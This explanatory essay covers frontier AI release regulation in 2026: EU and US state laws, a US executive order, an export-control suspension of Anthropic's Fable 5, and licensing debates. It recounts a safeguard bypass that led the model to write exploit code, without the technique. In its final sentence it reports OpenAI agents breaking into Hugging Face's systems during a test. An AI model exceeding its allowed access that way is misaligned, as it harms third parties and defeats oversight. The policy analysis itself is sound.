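The code is stricter about roles inside the company. It calls for a board committee or an independent body to oversee the risks, and for the executives who run the business to be responsible for managing them. Another executive, who does not also run research or product development, should monitor the risks, so a chief scientist would be a poor choice. Someone else should check that the arrangements work.

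The developer sends a full report on the model to the EU's AI Office by the time of release, or up to 15 working days later if it supplies an interim report first. It can release the model without waiting for a reply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or through experts, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU can forbid a model, but a ban will usually come after people have started using it.

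California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and gives the state much less power. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with over 10²⁶ calculations must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. The fine for a violation can reach $1 million.

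The duty to follow the framework makes a company's promise legally binding. But the company can change the promise, and then has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. Verification is weaker so far, because SB 53 gives the state no right to test a model. California passed laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Illinois already requires safety audits.

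The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that rule and brought the act close to California's law. Neither law lets the state stop a release. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's.

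### The executive order of June 2026

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary review:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The decision rests on classified tests of the model's ability to attack computer systems.
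2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

The 30 days come before the first limited release, which may be well before the public release. The order does not provide for a verdict when they end. On paper, the government can examine a model and delay its release only with the developer's consent.

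The order also includes a clause against compulsory licensing, but it only prevents anyone from reading the section on frontier models as authority for a licence. A later section preserves the powers government departments already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even if that person was in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

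Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. The concern was a way around Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon researchers had found. They had prompted the model to identify flaws in software, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. On these facts, this was a good argument from marginal risk, because blocking Fable 5 would not have kept that code from anybody.

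Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on the market. Administration officials contradicted its account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that the bypass gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5 and that Anthropic had dismissed their first warnings. A source close to the company replied that officials had given no details and had only asked it to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the officials were unnamed and the government never published its letter.

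Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies the two legal grounds that the letter cited. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Nobody had used that second power to cover every foreign person before. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and a bill to change this was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

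Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) adds that the department often sends such private letters, but normally about particular buyers linked to weapons programmes. It also reports speculation that the government singled out Anthropic because the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

A quick pause was defensible because someone had found a way around a very capable model's safeguards three days after its release. But the published accounts include neither a date for reviewing the pause nor a condition for ending it. The bypass also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users had been selected and already worked with fewer safeguards.

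On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Lutnick had confirmed relaxing the controls. Both models returned on 1 July. By Anthropic's account, government testers had found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, consulting the government's own specialists first might have prevented the shutdown.

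Anthropic then began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of such bypasses. It would score how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much work it leaves for the attacker, and how easily others could discover it. Agreeing on a scale before the next dispute is sensible, but the companies writing it would also be judged by it, so a government that relied on it would need to check the scoring.

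### The launch that needed no permission

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was almost ready when the government acted against Anthropic. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to limit the model to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The stated reason was the model's general ability, which a source compared to that of Anthropic's Mythos, and nobody pointed to a particular flaw. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

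OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies taking part, which numbered around 20. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. OpenAI agreed to the request as the fastest route to a broad launch, but objected to making such a process permanent, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems. The company also gave its own reason for a phased release, which was that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model.

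After further government tests, OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July quoted a White House official who denied this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, OpenAI had formal authority over the launch, but the government had much of the real authority. The government had just switched off a competitor's product overnight, so refusing a request would have been risky. OpenAI was already working with officials on the release before that, so fear was probably not its only motive for cooperating. This arrangement makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. If GPT-5.6 had caused a disaster, the government could have said that it never approved the release, and OpenAI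 could have pointed to the government's testing.

### The review framework since August

The administration finished its voluntary framework in August 2026 and kept it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed on 10 September that it was still unpublished. Outsiders learned most of what they know about it from people who attended briefings.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Officials from several agencies, rather than a single office, take part in each review. During the 30-day review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs everyone who uses it and limits its own staff's access. Fortune (2026) noted that these measures affect internal use, which many earlier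 proposals overlooked. However, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so a company could use a model internally for months and restrict it only for the review.

The framework leaves out models with published weights, even though no one can recall them after release. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering including them. The most capable models are now mostly closed, so the gap in coverage may be small, but it will widen if open models catch up.

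Officials defended the secrecy on grounds of national security and because the framework will keep changing. This defence has some merit, since a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that this might justify hiding the tests but not how the programme works. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives a precedent from American export rules. For decades, the government published the strength of encryption that needed a licence but kept its assessment methods classified.

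Secrecy also helps the largest companies. Firms that weren't invited to the briefings don't know what the government expects. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers were largely left out. A coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the text.

On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House accord. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December, and they aim to have the board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor who finds a failure reports it to the board committee. The accord is voluntary and gives the auditor no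 power to stop a release.

### What outside testers can do

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. By May 2026 it had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had completed more than 40 evaluations. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, explains that developers often supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and that the testers can work in classified settings. The testers can therefore measure what a model could do for an attacker who got past its filters, and can draw on secret knowledge of real weapons and attacks that private testers lack.

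CAISI depends on the developers' cooperation and the administration's support. It had no permanent legal standing in May. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that a new director, Collin Burns, was pushed out after four days amid White House concern about his ties to Anthropic. Days after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to De Mooy. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models before release, as it did with Fable 5's safeguards, and relies on voluntary access. Neither body can block a release, though Commerce could use CAISI's findings to justify another export-control letter.

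In June, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with support from its own technical staff and computing power. Since October, it has given a team from METR, the non-profit that reviewed its Risk Report, broader access, similar to an employee's. Embedded evaluators can ask to see experiments that a report leaves out, or talk to engineers who disagreed with it.

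Anthropic's policy gives these evaluators no power to stop a release. Their main leverage is that they might publish something embarrassing, and they have less leverage if the company can remove evidence from their reports or end their access. People who work alongside a development team may also come to adopt its assumptions. Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants face the same risk, but they work for a regulator that can order the plant to shut down. An AI company could give its embedded evaluators a smaller power, such as the right to send an objection to the board and get a written answer before the release.

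### The customer's own approval

A developer's release makes a model available, but a customer still has to decide whether to trust it with a particular job. For example, a water company that wants an AI agent to adjust the chlorine in a town's supply needs to know whether the agent will misread a faulty sensor. The developer may have tested whether the model helps terrorists, but that test wouldn't show this. Neither would a government review of the model's hacking ability, even if the developer advertised it.

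The water company should therefore run its own tests and have a named person approve this one use, as English hospitals are supposed to do with new software. The approval should state what the agent may change without asking, which readings require a person to take over, and which model version it covers.

The version matters because a customer that has tested only Fable 5 could receive answers from a model it has never approved. When Fable 5's filters block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter that Anthropic added in June also changed which requests got through. A customer should ask for notice of such changes and repeat the tests they affect.

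The water company should also be able to operate without the model. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 on a Friday evening without warning, and De Mooy points out that universities, health systems and banks now depend on suppliers that a government can switch off. If the company's staff no longer know how to set the chlorine by hand, a shutdown meant to stop hackers could endanger the town.

The customer fully controls its own use of the system, but that doesn't protect anyone from how other customers use it. The customer may also want the system too much to judge it well, like the RAF with its Chinooks. The townspeople who drink the water have no part in the decision.

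| Arrangement | Be told | Examine | Delay | Forbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, by about the time of release | Yes, since August 2026 | No waiting period | Yes, usually after release |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | No | No | No |
| US executive order | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | No |
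| Export-control letter of June 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes, for foreign nationals |
| US and UK testing institutes | By agreement | By agreement | No | No |
| Evaluators embedded at Anthropic | By agreement | By agreement | No | No |
| Auditors under the White House accord | By agreement | By agreement | No | No |
| Customer | What the developer shares | Through its own tests | Its own use only | Its own use only |

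### The case for a public licence

A public licensing requirement would make it illegal to release a frontier model without a regulator's approval. The strongest reason to require a licence is that the people who now decide on a release bear only a small part of the possible harm, so they may accept too much risk. Someone whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model, and had no chance to refuse the risk. A regulator can act for such people in a way customers and shareholders can't.

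A licensing requirement would also apply to competitors. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because rivals might carry on, and the requirement would remove much of that worry.

A more practical reason for licensing is that the US government showed in the summer of 2026 that it will intervene in releases even without a licensing law. The alternative to a licence may therefore be unwritten pressure, which is harder to predict or challenge. Anthropic said on the day it lost Fable 5 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

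### The case against it

Regulators may know too little to decide well. Few people understand frontier models, and the companies can pay them more than governments can. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, but others have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and judge models against it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models and that government agencies make the final decision. These centres depend on the Pentagon's money rather than developers'.

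A two-month licence review could also use up much of a leading company's advantage, and the public would wait longer for better tools, including those that find and repair security flaws. But if every competitor faces the same review, their ranking changes little.

A more serious objection is that an administration could delay a company's release because of the company's politics, its allies or its refusal of a military contract. The order against Anthropic doesn't prove that this happened, but nobody can rule it out, because the government never published its reasons. A licensing law could require written reasons and allow an appeal to a court, but courts are slow, and a company that wins after six months may already have lost its customers.

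Finally, some developers are outside a regulator's jurisdiction. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that reproduced Amazon's findings. An American regulator could keep Kimi off government computers but could not remove it from the internet. This weakens the case for refusing to release a model that adds little to what people can already download. It weakens the case much less for a model far more capable than the rest, which is also the kind most likely to bring a new danger.

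### What should happen when time runs out

Current American proposals differ mainly in who must prove what. The American AI Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 10 November, would require developers to let the NSA examine their most powerful models before release. The review would last 30 days and could be extended once by another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

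Anthropic's draft bill would make it harder for the government to stop a release. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. No other part of the government could suspend a model. This protects well against political misuse, but it favours release when the evidence is ambiguous. Under the bill, for example, the government could hardly have stopped the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because Anthropic knew only that it couldn't rule out the danger.

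The draft also relies on evaluators, and it lets the companies pay them as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. An evaluator would still want to be hired again, which would create a weaker form of the pressure that Boeing's in-house certifiers faced during the 737 MAX's development.

A Senate draft bill from September would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill had not become law by early December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described their plans for AI as unclear.

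De Mooy also wants models to be released by default when a review runs out of time, so that officials cannot block a model by doing nothing. Whether this is wise depends on how often reviewers would miss the deadline. Suppose 100 models arrive for review, ten of them unsafe, and the reviewers finish only half. Releasing the rest automatically would let five unsafe models reach the public unexamined, while holding them back would also hold back 45 safe ones. Automatic release is then the better rule only if releasing an unsafe model does less than nine times as much harm as holding back a safe one. The harm is surely far greater than that for a model that might help someone start an epidemic.

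In the United States, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the FDA orders a hold, which it must explain in writing. To put the drug on general sale, the company must wait for approval, however long that takes. An AI law could similarly allow a limited release after 30 days unless the reviewers object, but require approval before a developer releases a model with dangerous abilities to everyone or publishes its weights online. The 30 days should start only when the reviewers have the access they need, because otherwise a developer could use up the review period by cooperating slowly.

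### How far aircraft and medicines are a guide

AI developers are most like aircraft makers and drug companies in their incentives. All three produce most of the evidence about their own products, earn money from releasing them, and can harm people who had no say in the release. Regulators in each field depend on the companies' knowledge, so they need their own experts and a legal right to the data.

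The comparison with drugs and airliners is weaker for the release decision itself, because a frontier AI model has no stated use, as a drug does, and no agreed safety target, as an airliner does. A regulator could still license a model after checking it for a short list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but the licence wouldn't mean that the model was safe in general.

AI models also change faster than aircraft and cross borders more easily. Authorities would notice an airline flying an uncertified aircraft into their country, but anyone with an internet connection may be able to use a foreign model. Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters within three weeks of launch. If every such change needed new approval, as a significant change to an aircraft's design does, licensing could delay urgent repairs to safeguards. A regulator would have to let developers strengthen protections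 immediately, and examine the changes afterwards.

Aviation and medicine have stricter rules than AI for testing a product before it goes on sale. A prototype airliner needs special permission for its test flights, and the FDA can stop a drug trial before the first volunteer takes a dose. The American AI review begins when a developer is nearly ready to share a model with others, but models can also do harm during internal testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during one of OpenAI's own tests.
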